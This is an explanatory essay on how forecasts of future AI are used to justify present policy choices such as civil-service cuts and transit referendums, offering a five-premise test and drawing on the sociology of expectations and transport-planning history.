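# How anticipated AI capabilities are used to justify present policy choices, and how to assess such arguments

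## What an argument from future AI says, and the five premises it needs

An argument from future AI defends a decision taken today by pointing to what people expect AI to do later. Politicians, companies and campaigners use such arguments to justify cutting or raising budgets and passing or holding back laws. Each argument relies on an expectation, which is a publicly stated belief about what a technology will do, on which other people then act. Similar arguments came up before today's AI systems, among philosophers debating nanotechnology in the 2000s and among transport planners when driverless cars began to look plausible.

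In autumn 2014, voters in Pinellas County, Florida, decided on a transit plan called Greenlight Pinellas, which would have raised the sales tax by one cent to pay for more buses and a 24-mile light rail line (Marrero 2014, *Cato Institute fellow critical of Greenlight Pinellas light rail*). Jeff Brandes, a Republican state senator who opposed the plan, often said, "It's like they're designing the pony express in the world of the telegraph." (The telegraph made the pony express, a horseback mail service, obsolete in 1861.) According to Morris, in *Are Trains and Self-Driving Cars Headed for a (Political) Collision?*, Brandes expected technology, above all self-driving vehicles, to transform mass transit within 15 or 20 years, which is when the trains would have started running. The referendum failed (Brown 2015, *Bus-centric planning good for short run in Pinellas*), though Morris had found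 that the sales tax played a far larger part in the debate than self-driving cars did.

In October 2026, twelve years later, the Dutch government announced that it would cut an estimated 25,000 full-time jobs in central government. According to *Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026), it expects to save €900 million in 2027 and €3.5 billion a year from 2035, and it will publish its goals and savings plans for AI in the first quarter of 2027. AI is only one of the means, and the responsible minister, Eric van der Burg, seeks the largest gain from simpler policy with fewer exceptions (Dagblad010, *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen*, 2026). But the part of the plan that relies on AI has the same form as Brandes's case against the trains, because in both someone expects a machine to take over a job and decides about public money before the machine arrives.

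### Capability, adoption and result

People who say "AI can do it" may be making a claim about capability, adoption or result. Capability is what an AI system can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption means a particular organisation has the system working at scale. Result is the change in service, cost or learning that follows from adoption, after accounting for new costs and new demand. A system can be capable without being adopted, and can be adopted without producing a result.

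An AI system may be capable of a task without being used for it. Suppose 18 officials answer letters about a welfare benefit, and in a test an AI assistant drafts a correct reply after reading a letter and its file. The officials may still keep writing the replies themselves, because half the files are on paper or because the office's lawyers won't let the assistant read them. Many public bodies are in this position. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) cites an OECD finding that government AI projects "often remain in pilot phases", and adds that almost a tenth of English health trusts still had no electronic patient record in February 2025.

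Suppose the office does get the assistant working. In a ten-month French government trial, an assistant cut the time officials spent writing by about 12% and summarising documents by 16%. If each of the 18 officials writes for ten hours a week and summarises for five, the same percentages would free 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 hours each, or 36 hours across the office, roughly one full-time post. Officials may use that time to shorten the queue, or may do little with it. It becomes a cashable saving, meaning one that reduces spending, only if a manager rearranges the work so that one of the jobs disappears. A better assistant than the one in the trial will free more hours, but a manager will still have to reorganise the work to reduce spending.

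Claimants can use chatbots too, which may add to the office's work. Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and his co-authors, whose work The Straits Times also describes, documented 84 cases in 11 countries of "agentic flooding", a surge in complaints, court claims and other requests that people send to government with AI's help. In the imaginary office, AI has cut a job from 15 hours a week to 13. If the post grows by about 15% and the work grows in proportion, the job takes 15 hours again, and the office saves no time even though the AI has the expected capability and staff have adopted it.

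### The five premises

Written out in full, an argument from future AI needs five claims.

1. Capability: AI will be able to do the task by a certain date.
2. Adoption: this organisation will have it working by then.
3. Result: the promised change in service, cost or learning will follow.
4. Fit: the proposed policy is the best response to that result.
5. Timing: the decision has to come now, rather than later or in stages.

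The argument needs all five premises, so it can never be more probable than the least probable of them. Fit and timing are easy to overlook because they concern the policy more than the technology, but people who agree on everything technical can still disagree about them. The French government has measured time savings from the assistant and is giving it to all public-sector workers, but it has also said that it will not accept an AI that replaces civil servants. An argument can also fail on timing even if its forecast is right. If self-driving vehicles do take over in Pinellas in 2034, people without cars still needed a way to get to work in 2024.

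If a premise fails, the argument fails, but the policy may still be justified on other grounds. Light rail can be poor value in a spread-out county whether or not self-driving cars arrive, and Brandes himself suggested rapid buses as a cheaper alternative.

In ordinary speech, politicians rarely state more than two of the five premises. In an invented but typical example, a minister says, "We won't be hiring more caseworkers, because AI will soon be processing these claims." The table sets out what the minister would have to defend.

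| Premise | The claim in full | How much of it the minister said |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | By 2028 AI will decide these claims as accurately as caseworkers do | Half: "soon" is not a date, and "processing" leaves out how well |
| Adoption | This agency will have the system working in all its offices by 2028 | Implied, with no word on the agency's files, software or staff |
| Result | Claims will cost less and take no longer, after counting checks, appeals and extra claims | Nothing |
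| Fit | A hiring freeze is a better use of the gain than, say, a shorter queue | Nothing |
| Timing | The freeze must start this year and not when the system works | Nothing |

The long version makes clear that the agency has neither the caseworkers nor the system between this year and 2028. The word "soon" in the short version obscures this gap.

### Six uses of the same expectation

One expectation can support quite different decisions, and which premise deserves the hardest look depends on the decision.

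Brandes's case against the trains is a substitution argument, which opposes providing X on the grounds that the new technology will provide it instead. It depends most on the result premise, because the new technology has to deliver what X would have delivered. In Human Transit's *no, autonomous cars will not "abolish transit" in dense cities* (2014), the transit consultant Jarrett Walker attacked that premise. He argued that self-driving cars still take up road space, which is scarce in dense cities, and that "technology never changes geometric facts". He could make this objection without doubting the engineers. SaintPetersBlog's *Jeff Brandes* reports a more modest argument, in which Brandes urged a transit committee to keep as many options open as it could. That argument needs only the premise that the future is uncertain, which is much easier to defend than a forecast of which technology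 will win.

Advance saving means counting the expected savings in the budget now. It depends on adoption, because the budget shrinks on a fixed date whether or not the organisation has a working system by then. Tom Lash, who covers government for the Dutch outlet De Correspondent, complained in NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen* that the cabinet takes the money away first and looks for the efficiencies afterwards. In PSA's *Government Cuts* (2026), New Zealand's public-service union more bluntly called it "a gamble" to cut 8,700 workers in the hope that AI would fill the gap. The union has members to protect, but state secretary Eric van der Burg unexpectedly agrees with it on the order of events. He told van Trigt (2026), in *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*, that government must invest first and can save after that.

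When the policy is preparation, a government instead spends money now, on training, computers or a new tax system, so that it will be ready. The case for this spending depends mainly on the premise about AI's future capability. If AI never reaches the expected capability, or develops in a different form, the country will have prepared for something that did not happen.

The race argument is that others will develop the technology first. It is weakest on timing, because a country that buys or copies the technology three years late may do fine even if AI remakes an industry. Anyone making the argument has to show that coming second would do serious harm and that the leader's advantage would last.

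Two uses of the argument concern regulation. The case for regulating before the technology arrives depends on fit, because legislators have to write rules for a system nobody has watched in use, and they may miss the actual harm or lock in a remedy that does not work. The case for waiting again depends on timing, because it assumes that harm will come slowly enough, or be reversible enough, for a government to act once it can see what is happening. Waiting therefore requires a forecast, although its supporters sometimes present it as a neutral course that requires none. A minister who talks of a race when discussing subsidies and of waiting when discussing rules may be consistent, but only if AI will come fast enough to justify the spending and slowly enough to regulate afterwards.

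### Nordmann's "if and then"

In these examples, someone moves from a forecast to a decision in a single sentence, and philosophers have looked closely at how that step goes wrong. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) discussed nanotechnology, and in particular people who were already debating the ethics of technically enhanced human beings. He noticed a recurring sentence that opens with a possible development and continues with a consequence that demands immediate attention. By the end of the sentence, the possible development is presented as inevitable. He called this "foreshortening the conditional".

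One of his examples concerns ageing. It is fair to say that if medicine could ever defeat ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounts to killing. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can defeat ageing within a relevant period is already complicit in murder. This version leaves out the "if" and the question of whether anybody can do it. Another example is a preparation argument of the kind described above, that because molecular manufacturing might be possible within 20 to 50 years, societies should start reorganising their economies for an age of abundance.

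Trend lines make the step easier. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words on a screen. The devices transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, in 2006. The draft projected roughly the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued. Nordmann argued that spelling by concentrating is different from transmitting a thought, so progress at the first doesn't establish a trend for the second.

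He had three complaints about this reasoning. It is credulous, it uses scarce ethical attention on remote prospects while present developments go unexamined, and it raises questions about beings so unlike us that the questions may not even be intelligible. He contrasted it with the debate over global warming, which he considered respectable. There, he said, the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible, and only then argued about remedies. Foreshortening omits this examination of present conditions, which alone determine whether the "if" can come true. In terms of the five premises, a speaker who foreshortens treats capability as a fact and goes straight to timing, skipping adoption and result.

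One of Nordmann's own examples now looks mistaken. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, so the possibility of such AI deserves thought. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible" and objected that failing to rule something out is no reason to take it seriously. Fewer than twenty years later, chatbots were drafting court claims for the public and ministers were planning budgets around the next generation of systems. Bostrom's advice was better. Nordmann's rule of looking first at present conditions is still sound, but dismissing a forecast because it sounds fantastic is a mistake too, as is the credulity he warned against.

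### Hansson on mere possibility

Sometimes nobody can say how likely the "if" is. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, took up that situation, also with nanotechnology in mind, and coined the term "mere possibility argument" for a conclusion that somebody draws from the bare fact that an action may have some consequence. It comes in a negative and a positive form:

- A can lead to B. B would be bad. So do not do A.
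- A can lead to B. B would be good. So do A.

Hansson thought such reasoning was sometimes right. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol and is about to put it to his head and pull the trigger for fun, a warning that it could be loaded should make him put it down, even though there is no reason to think it is. But anyone can produce such arguments without limit. Almost any action might, through some chain of events, lead to a war. People therefore tend to weigh only the possibilities that someone happens to have raised, or to pick the ones that suit them.

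He proposed two tests. The test of alternative effects is to check whether A could just as plausibly lead to an opposite outcome that matters at least as much. The test of alternative causes is to check whether B, or something as good or bad, is just as plausible without A. His example for the second test is the fear of a "nano divide" between rich and poor, which applies to any useful new technology and so isn't an argument against any particular one.

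Both tests weaken the invented minister's argument, even if the claim is only that "AI could clear the backlog, so we should buy AI instead of hiring." The spread of AI could also lengthen the backlog, which is hard to call far-fetched given 84 documented cases of flooding. The backlog might also shrink without AI if parliament removed exceptions from the rules, which is where van der Burg expects his largest gain. Hansson cautioned that opposing possibilities of equal weight cancel the argument but do not prove its reverse, so it does not follow that the minister should hire.

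He meant the tests for cases where people know too little to assign a meaningful probability, and he did not let a speaker appeal to mere possibility when better evidence points the other way. In his example, "Cigarettes can kill you" sounds like the newspaper scares about eggs and milk until the speaker adds that about half of smokers die early from smoking. Much of the argument about AI in offices can already include figures of this kind, because governments have run trials and timed people. Hansson later took a view close to Nordmann's on attention as well, warning in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that unrealistic scenarios in applied ethics do harm when they draw people away from more urgent matters.

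### All planning acts on forecasts

Anyone who defends a policy by pointing to future AI has a good reply to both philosophers, that all planning depends on forecasts. The supporters of Greenlight Pinellas were forecasting too. They assumed that the county would still want trains decades later, and Chris Steinocher, who ran the local chamber of commerce and backed the plan, predicted that driverless cars would carry people to and from conventional bus and rail lines. Governments build schools for children who are not yet born. A council that ignores every forecast is in effect predicting that things will stay as they are. A bad enough outcome can also justify some preparation even when it is unlikely, as with flood defences.

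So the form of the argument is not a fallacy. Nordmann implicitly accepts this by making an exception for global warming. Grunwald, replying to him in the debate over nanotechnology, concluded that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they are offering. When an argument from future AI is bad, one of its premises is at fault, and a critic has to identify which one.

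Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, borrows Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell's idea of a "proximate future" that is always just around the corner. She objects that talk of such a future creates urgency, while nobody can disprove what has not happened yet. She is right about claims that something will happen "soon", but a claim that names a date, an organisation and a measure can be tested. Brandes did at least name a date. His 15 or 20 years run out between 2029 and 2034, and anyone will then be able to check how people in Pinellas County get to work.

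## Find out who holds the expectation and what it does for them

By the time a forecast about AI reaches a budget debate, some of the people who made or repeated it have gained by doing so. Since the 1990s, sociologists of technology have studied how people make and use forecasts about technology, under the name "sociology of expectations". The Expectations Network, which scholars in the field set up in 2002, holds that expectations strongly influence whether new technologies succeed, and that early hype is often far greater than what follows justifies. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes its approach as looking at the future instead of into it. This means studying how people use predictions now to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty, rather than trying to predict what a technology will do.

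Knowing who holds an expectation and what it does for them helps an assessor judge how much weight the speaker's confidence deserves. It also helps explain why a policy can survive long after the evidence for it has weakened. It doesn't show whether the forecast is right.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The field's central idea comes from the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente, who argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that people convert promises into requirements. He traced this conversion at three scales: one research project at the chemicals company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology as a field, and the worldwide race for high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project. Van Lente and Arie Rip later wrote that once an option is labelled a technical promise, the promise can become "a requirement to be achieved", which technologists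 must work on and others must support (quoted in Bareis and Katzenbach 2021, *Talking AI into Being*).

The invented benefits agency from the previous section can show the steps.

1. A consultant tells the ministry that AI could decide benefit claims, and officials accept this as plausible. It is still one option among several.
2. The ministry puts it in a strategy, where "AI could decide claims" becomes "AI will decide 60% of claims by 2029".
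3. Money and mandates follow. The agency gets a budget line and an AI unit, whose staff have the job of meeting the 60%.
4. Other people adjust. Vendors build for the contract, and the agency stops training caseworkers.
5. Dropping out becomes costly. The minister would have to admit a mistake, the unit would lose its posts, and the agency no longer has enough caseworkers to go back to.

Nobody has to re-examine the original claim about AI at any of these steps. By the fourth, people in meetings are asking whether the project is on schedule, and no longer whether AI can decide claims well. An assessor can often date the steps from public documents. If the budget line is older than the first proper test, the project was funded on the basis of the promise, before there was evidence from a proper test.

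Researchers and funders may go through the process several times. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) explains that a vague picture of a possible world leads to more specific requirements, which justify a protected space with its own funding, and the work done there feeds the next round of promises. The gap between promise and technology doesn't always shrink with each round. Expectations can also collapse suddenly, and after a period of disappointment they may grow again with almost the same content.

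People who promise a technology can keep their credibility when it fails. *Democracy versus innovation* (2019), an essay on a Delft University of Technology weblog, observes that when a promised technology disappoints, its promoters blame too little money, too much law or a society that was not ready. These explanations are sometimes true, but they also turn the failure into a case for more money or fewer rules and leave the promoters' credibility unexamined.

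### Why people act on a future they cannot check

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown, van Lente and colleagues, 2006) calls expectations "generative" because they guide activity, lend it legitimacy and attract investment. They also coordinate people who have never met. An engineer learns a new technique because investors are paying for it, the investors pay because a ministry plans to buy, and the ministry plans to buy because engineers seem to be making progress. Each needs only moderate confidence in the technology if they are confident that the others will carry on. Some expensive failures have needed this mutual encouragement, but many useful technologies have too, so it would be wrong to dismiss promises as trickery.

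In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the economic sociologist Jens Beckert argued that firms and investors rely on "fictional expectations" when the future is too uncertain to calculate. He called these expectations fictional, though not necessarily false, because an investor can act as if a described future will arrive when the description is coherent and convincing, much as a reader goes along with a novel. Beckert also noted, in a remark that Bareis and Katzenbach quote, that people take a technological success in one field as proof that something similar can happen in another. Senator Brandes's line about the pony express relies on this kind of analogy, and it is not evidence about self-driving vehicles in Florida. When an argument from future AI sounds convincing, it helps to separate the parts that rest on a measurement from the parts that rest on an analogy.

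Sometimes a whole state shares a vision of the future. In 2009, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea and introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries", meaning "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people think science and technology can bring about. Unlike an expectation, an imaginary concerns how people ought to live as well as what a technology will do, so test results are less likely to change it. Of the five premises, imaginaries mainly affect fit. A government that already thinks of AI as a means to national greatness or social order will tend to find that the policies it favours are the best response to AI.

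### Who is certain, and how close they stand to the work

Ministers often hear about a technology from people who neither build it nor oppose it, and people in that position tend to be the most confident. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, drew this pattern as a curve and called it the "certainty trough". The curve plots people's uncertainty against their distance from where researchers produce the knowledge. Uncertainty is high among those who run the tests, because they have watched things go wrong. It drops among those who use the results, such as programme managers and buyers. It rises again among outsiders and competitors, who may have moral, economic or political objections.

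Brown and Michael looked for the pattern in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They drew on documents going back two decades or more, interviews with researchers, surgeons and officials, and focus groups with the public. In the early 1990s, new genetic methods had seemed likely to stop the human body rejecting pig organs, and one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996 but did not. About a decade later, the interviewees looked back with some embarrassment. A researcher recalled heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig heart at fifty, and pointed out that a large drug company had seen a market for the drugs that suppress rejection. A regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed imminent, so the official committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, who might have judged the use of animal cells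 in the brain.

The researchers then asked about stem cells, the new hope at the time. A kidney surgeon who had lived through the disappointment thought stem cells would meet fewer obstacles, because putting a pig kidney into a human was "an unnatural thing to do". A biotechnology researcher from the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, which had started much of the interest in cloning, expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls" and blamed the hype on the need to raise money. Those closest to the laboratory expected the next technology to meet similar obstacles, while those further away treated the first failure as a special case.

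Scientists with companies to fund don't fit neatly on MacKenzie's curve, because they are close to the work yet publicly very sure of it. Brown and Michael attributed this to the two roles such people have. As researchers they are cautious, but as entrepreneurs they speak confidently and use their own results to attract investors. An assessor who reads that "a leading scientist expects" something should therefore find out which role the scientist was in, and compare the remark with what the same person wrote in a technical paper. Brown and Michael also pointed out that entrepreneurs can gain at once from a rising share price, while a later failure usually hurts investors, patients and public policymakers.

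They called their evidence a small snapshot, and the trough describes people's certainty, not their accuracy. Cautious insiders can be wrong too. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient, 28 years after the British company's date. The pattern may also be weaker in AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) notes that the capabilities of systems under development are opaque to almost everyone outside a few firms. An insider's confidence may therefore reflect a test result that nobody else has seen, and it is better to ask for that result than to trust or discount the confidence.

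### Four national AI strategies with one story

Bareis and Katzenbach applied these ideas to governments. They studied fourteen official documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, including national strategies, an American executive order and a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. They read the documents closely, together rather than by country, grouped the recurring themes, and worked out how the themes formed a story.

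The story was much the same everywhere. Governments first presented AI as inevitable. The Chinese plan predicted that AI would profoundly change human society, and Macron said the revolution was "happening today". Governments then presented AI as necessary because other countries were competing. The German high-tech strategy warned that at this stage "the fast beat the slow", and the US defence department linked a failure to adopt AI to weaker alliances and a lower standard of living. Finally, governments said the outcome was uncertain, so the country needed leadership, which they offered to provide.

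Bareis and Katzenbach point out that AI's course cannot be both fixed and open to shaping by leaders. "Inevitable" takes the place of evidence for capability and adoption, and "race" takes the place of an argument about timing, so a policymaker who relies on both words leaves three of the five premises unsupported.

The countries differed over what AI was for. Germany emphasised manufacturing and ethical principles. France wanted AI to serve human flourishing, for example through early diagnosis and zero-emission transport. The Trump administration promised a free market that would empower the American worker, and the Chinese government wanted systems that could sense and forecast threats to social stability. These governments drew different programmes from the same forecast, which is good evidence that a forecast alone isn't enough to show that a policy fits it.

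The study also argues that the strategies help to produce the futures they describe, because governments back them with research money and rules that later governments will find hard to reverse. That is plausible, but the two scholars interpreted documents, which can only show what governments wrote. They would need budgets and later decisions to show that the strategies limited later choices, and they acknowledge that implementation meets resistance and is far from linear. They also remarked in passing that recent advances in AI were "severely hyped", without testing any system. AI has improved so much since 2021 that the strategies' forecast of large disruption now looks more accurate than that remark.

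### What AI company leaders say about AGI

Companies tell such stories too. In autumn 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a short essay called *The Intelligence Age*, and Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, published a much longer one, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both concern very powerful AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Barkett compared the two essays line by line and found four moves in both:

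- The author steps back from the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei explains that he dislikes grandiose talk and does not want to sound like a propagandist, and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
- AI's arrival appears as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the agricultural and industrial ages to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up decades of disputed research and investment as "deep learning worked".
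- The author admits a risk and quickly absorbs it into the optimistic picture. Altman raises the loss of jobs and answers with the lamplighter, whose trade nobody now misses.
- The firm becomes indispensable without any mention of its commercial interests. Neither essay discusses revenue, investors or competitors.

Barkett thinks the resemblance reflects the two firms' shared position more than their leaders' personalities, since competitors have reasons to sound different. Two essays are thin evidence for this, and Barkett concedes that imitation or shared market pressures may explain part of the resemblance. Barkett also examines only how the essays work as texts, not whether anyone believed them.

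Amodei's essay lists five things that limit how far intelligence can speed up progress, such as the pace of the physical world and the need for data. Barkett accepts that the list is a real attempt at analysis, but argues that it serves to make the optimistic numbers look carefully reasoned. A method that treats a missing caveat as overconfidence and an included one as rhetoric will fault every author. It would be fairer to ask whether each caveat changes the forecast. Barkett does say the point is only that Altman's and Amodei's visions can't replace public deliberation, not that they are wrong.

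*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) goes further, arguing that ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints, while "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at an indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise now and investment keeps coming. The paper is theoretical and uses selected statements by AGI's leaders and promoters to illustrate nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern the technology (what AGI is, what it would do, when it will come and how it will earn money), and five concern its consequences, from government and the economy to human survival.

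When a policy rests on "AGI by 2030", an assessor first needs to settle which definition of AGI the speaker has in mind. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might come in "a few thousand days", and in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Press reports say that OpenAI and Microsoft have set $100 billion in profits as the threshold for AGI. That is a financial test, so a school or a hospital cannot use it to judge what the system can do.

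But the theory of deep hype is hard to test. It treats both promises of abundance and warnings of catastrophe as hype, and both near and distant dates as ways to hold attention, so almost anything a company leader says will confirm it. One of its own examples also counts against it. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. That date has not moved back, and people will soon be able to check whether AGI has arrived by then, if they can agree on what counts as AGI.

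### Five questions for the assessor

These studies suggest five questions to put to any argument from future AI, before turning to the evidence for its premises.

1. Who made the claim, and how close were they to the work?
2. Who repeats it, and did they check it?
3. What does the claim obtain for them?
4. What happens to them if it fails?
5. Can anyone check it by a stated date?

Ten reports may rest on a single source. *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010) studies firms that produce and sell knowledge about the future. A ministry may cite a consultancy, which cites an analyst firm, which surveyed executives who had been reading the consultancy's reports. The claim then sounds like a consensus, but it has no more evidence behind it than the first person had.

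People who make claims about future AI may gain money, time, a mandate, or protection from a rule. Such claims can also excuse inaction. For example, a government that expects AI to clear a hospital queue can put off hiring doctors.

The fourth question shows how much a statement is worth as evidence. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that a vendor's system will work by 2028, and the vendor promises that it will. Vendors nearly always promise this. Say that 95% of those whose systems will work do so, and 80% of those whose systems won't. The officials should then raise their estimate to

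(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.38 / 0.86, or about 44%.

They have learned almost nothing from the promise. Now suppose the vendor has to sign a contract to refund the whole fee if the system misses the date. As many vendors with good systems sign as made the promise, but only 20% of the others sign. A signature raises the estimate to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.12), or 76%. The numbers are invented, but in general a claim is more informative when someone who knew it was false would have had a reason not to make it. For the same reason, a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight, as when the Dutch minister Eric van der Burg agreed with critics of his own job cuts that investment must come first.

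The Dutch plan itself does only partly well on these questions. The cabinet made the claim, which gives it a smaller budget on paper from 2027. If the savings don't arrive, government departments will have to cover the shortfall, and the ministers who announced the plan may well have left office by 2035. The plan does better on dates, since it names sums for 2027 and 2035. But nobody can yet say what share of those sums depends on AI, because the government hasn't published its savings plans for AI. A member of parliament could reasonably ask for that share, with its own dates, before voting on the budget.

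### An interested forecast can still be true

The answers to the five questions can't show that a forecast is wrong. A company that profits from predicting better AI may still predict it correctly. Its interest is a reason to look for independent evidence, and if that evidence supports the forecast, the interest no longer matters.

Forecasts about technology can also change the outcome. A forecast is performative if it helps to bring about, or to prevent, what it describes. Economists' models are a standard example, cited in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Traders and officials who use a model may make the economy behave more like it. AI shows the effect on a large scale. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 a group led by SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion more. Belsunces Gonçalves sees these sums, raised for a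 technology without an agreed definition, as a sign of speculation. The money also paid for computers and researchers, which made the promised capabilities more likely.

Money and mandates do more to make some of the five premises true than others. Investment can improve capability, and an order from a minister can force adoption, but neither guarantees the result. Suppose the benefits agency announces that AI will soon decide its claims. Trainees stay away, experienced caseworkers leave, and by 2028 the agency has to use whatever system it can buy, good or bad. The minister's forecast that AI would process the claims has come true, but claimants may not be getting correct decisions any faster.

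A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, for instance if a warning of job losses leads a government to retrain people in time. In either case, the forecaster should say what the forecast assumes about policy. If AI will transform an industry only because the state subsidises it, the transformation is not an independent reason for the subsidy. The government instead has to argue that the subsidy would bring about something good and is a better use of the money than the alternatives.

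Critics of AI hype should answer the same five questions, because they, including New Zealand's public-service union, also have expectations and interests. The Roslin researcher who doubted stem cells was talking about a technology that competed with the field under discussion, and Brown and Michael noted that such doubts help to hold a technology back. Academic critics have less money at stake, but they have reputations and a growing field of study. The first Hype Studies Conference took place in September 2025 at Belsunces Gonçalves's university, the Open University of Catalonia. These interests don't make the critics wrong, just as an interest in a share price doesn't make Altman wrong.

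Some of their claims have also aged badly. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defined AI hype as claims and descriptions without empirical or rigorous theoretical support. This is a good definition because it depends on evidence rather than motive, and it allows that a claim can be hype when made and still turn out to be true. But the paper's examples included the idea that AI systems have general reasoning ability, and the evidence for that is far stronger now than it was in 2024. *Deep Hype* goes further and declares AGI "not technically feasible". That is also a forecast, and a bold one, since the same paper says nobody has settled what AGI means. It gives no date or test by which the forecast could be shown to be wrong.

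## Compare the argument with transport planning's record

Brandes's forecast for Pinellas County still has a few years to run. But transport planners faced this kind of argument long before he made it, and often since, so some cases are now old enough to judge. Some places built the trains and others did not, and enough time has passed in both to see which technology arrived.

### Personal rapid transit and the ballots of 2014 to 2018

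Before driverless cars, opponents of light rail pointed to personal rapid transit, in which small automatic cabins run on their own track and take each group of passengers straight to its stop. According to Streetsblog LA's *Tampa Republican* (2014), they treated it as "the one true transportation technology of the future". Working systems have carried students in Morgantown, West Virginia, since 1975 and linked a car park to a terminal at London's Heathrow airport since 2011. But the cabins need a track along every street they serve, so a citywide network would cost a great deal before it carried many people, and no large city has built one. Meanwhile, light rail opened in more than a dozen American cities.

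The 2014 Greenlight Pinellas plan included 65% more bus service as well as the railway. It would have raised the transit agency's income from about $30 million to $130 million a year, according to SaintPetersBlog's *Epilogue*. Voters rejected the plan 62% to 38%. The next morning Kenneth Welch, who chaired the agency's board, told Bay News 9 (2014) that without new money it would have to cut routes or make passengers wait longer. The county still has no light rail. In 2022 it opened the SunRunner, a rapid bus line of the kind Brandes had suggested. His forecast was most relevant to trains that would start running around 2030, but the vote also stopped the extra buses, which could have started much sooner.

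Two years later Sound Transit, the Seattle region's rail agency, asked voters for $54 billion to build light rail and other lines over 25 years. Bryan Mistele, the head of the traffic-data company INRIX, wrote in the *Seattle Times* that the project would largely be obsolete before it was complete. One of his major reasons was that driverless cars would relieve congestion by driving closer together and parking more efficiently. Geoff Patrick of Sound Transit replied that cars driving away empty after dropping people off could easily cancel the gain.

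About 54% of voters approved the plan. It paid for an extension to downtown Redmond, which opened in 2025. By then Sound Transit was tens of billions of dollars short of what it needed for the rest, largely because construction had become more expensive. Those costs, rather than driverless cars, make Mistele's advice to be wary of a 25-year commitment look better now than it did in 2016.

In May 2018 Nashville voters rejected, by 64% to 36%, a plan for light rail, a downtown tunnel and more buses that would have cost about $5.4 billion to build. TransitCenter's *Robot Cars vs. Transit*, a leaflet from a foundation that promotes public transport, blamed the defeat partly on "AV [autonomous vehicle] propaganda" from the Koch brothers, two industrialists who funded free-market campaigns. In 2024 about two-thirds of the city's voters approved a tax for a cheaper, $3.1 billion plan for buses,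 pavements and traffic signals. In autumn 2026 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced that it was enlarging its service area in Nashville (Waymo, 2026).

### Hyperloop and the Ontario airport tunnel

Opponents of a project can also cite a technology that nobody has built. In 2008 California's voters approved almost $10 billion in bonds for a high-speed railway, on the promise of trains between San Francisco and Los Angeles by 2020. In 2013 Elon Musk published *Hyperloop Alpha*, a paper that opened with his disappointment in the railway and proposed carrying passengers in capsules through a low-pressure tube instead. He estimated that this would cost about $6 billion, compared with the $68 billion then estimated for the railway.

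By the paper's figures, capsules with 28 seats would leave every 30 seconds at the busiest times. That is 120 × 28 = 3,360 people an hour, about as many as one motorway lane carries in cars. Nobody has opened a commercial hyperloop, and the best-funded company in the field, Hyperloop One, closed at the end of 2023. The railway has also yet to carry a passenger, and its estimated cost has passed $100 billion. Californians were right to doubt the railway's forecasts, but the hyperloop was not a better alternative.

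Musk was also involved in plans for a link to Ontario airport, east of Los Angeles. The county transport authority had considered a rail link that would have cost more than $1 billion. In 2021 it began negotiating with Musk's tunnelling firm, the Boring Company, which offered a tunnel for electric cars at less than a tenth of that price. The firm dropped out in 2022 without submitting a final proposal. The authority kept planning a tunnel, and the estimate rose to about half a billion dollars. A shuttle bus between the nearest railway station and the airport also began running in 2022. The low price had persuaded officials to set the rail link aside before they had the higher estimate.

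### Did the technology claim move votes?

A ballot defeat after a campaign that mentioned driverless cars doesn't show that the argument about the cars caused it. The Pinellas plan lost by 24 points, so erasing the margin would have required 12 points of the vote to switch from No to Yes. Brandes's argument therefore decided the result only if about one No voter in five (12 ÷ 62) would have voted Yes without it.

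The best evidence of why people voted No is a poll of 400 voters commissioned within two days of the election by the Tampa Bay Partnership, a business group that supported the plan. SaintPetersBlog reported that the sales tax was by far the most common reason. Voters also doubted that the county would abolish the property tax that the sales tax was meant to replace, and people in the north of the county saw little in the plan for them. Driverless cars are not among the reasons the article lists.

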